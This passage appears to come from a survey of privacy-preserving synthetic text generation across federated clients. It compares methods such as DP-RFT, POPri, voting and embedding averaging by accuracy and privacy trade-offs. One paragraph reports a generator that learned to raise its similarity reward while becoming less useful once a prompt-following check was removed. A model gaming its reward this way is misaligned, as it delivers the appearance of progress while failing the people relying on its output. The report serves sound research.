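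In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use noisy similarity scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained a three-billion-parameter generator this way, then trained GPT-2 on the generator's texts and tested how well it predicted real medical abstracts. At an epsilon of 1, GPT-2's accuracy was 33.0 per cent with the untuned generator, 34.6 with voting, 36.8 with reinforcement learning and 41.6 when it trained directly on the private abstracts. Voting did slightly better than reinforcement learning on meeting transcripts, and direct training beat both on all four datasets.

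A generator can also learn to score well without becoming more useful. When Xu and colleagues removed a check that the generated text followed its prompt, its similarity to the private abstracts rose from 0.47 to 0.56, but GPT-2's accuracy fell from 38.3 to 36.9 per cent.

Scoring texts by average similarity may also disadvantage unusual clients. Suppose nine tenths of a federation's notes are about cardiology and one tenth about dermatology, and a generated text has a similarity of 0.8 to notes from its own field and 0.2 to the others. A cardiology text then averages 0.74 and a dermatology text 0.26, so training favours cardiology. With nearest-neighbour voting, dermatology texts would still receive the tenth of the votes that comes from dermatology notes. POPri compares only answers to the same prompt, which reduces this effect if the prompt already sets the topic.

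Clients' feedback doesn't help if none of the texts they score are suitable. In the POPri paper, Hou and colleagues give the example of clients whose data are all in Spanish while the public model writes only English. These clients must still score the English texts, and their scores may reinforce a model that is useless to them. Training on the clients' own text avoids this problem.

### Getting more from weak clients than votes

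Voting may be limited more by how little information the votes carry than by the noise. Tan and colleagues compared two methods on medical abstracts. Voting on texts from GPT-3.5 gave a next-word accuracy of 32.7 per cent without noise and 32.4 per cent at an epsilon of 1. Their own method, which finetunes a generator of 140 million parameters on the private text, lost much more accuracy to noise, falling from 44.6 to 36.7 per cent, but still scored higher than voting.

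Tan and colleagues tested their method on pooled data, but a generator this small could suit a federation. At 32 bits, its weights, gradients and optimiser values take about 2 GB of memory, not counting activations. Many clients that are too weak to train a 7B model could train this one, which would also spread the noise over more clients.

*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) generates text from averaged embeddings, without finetuning or voting. Clients first report, under encryption, which region of the embedding space their text falls in. For regions that contain enough texts, they then contribute to a noisy average of the embeddings, and the server turns each average back into text. The method takes two short exchanges, needs no labels and is not limited to a fixed list of candidates, but it requires two servers that do not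 share what they learn.

On four datasets, the method did about as well as the best existing method for pooled data. But by design it avoids producing text close to rare records, because such text could expose the people they describe. This rule would protect the privacy of a weak client whose records resemble nobody else's, but the client would lose its influence on the synthetic data.
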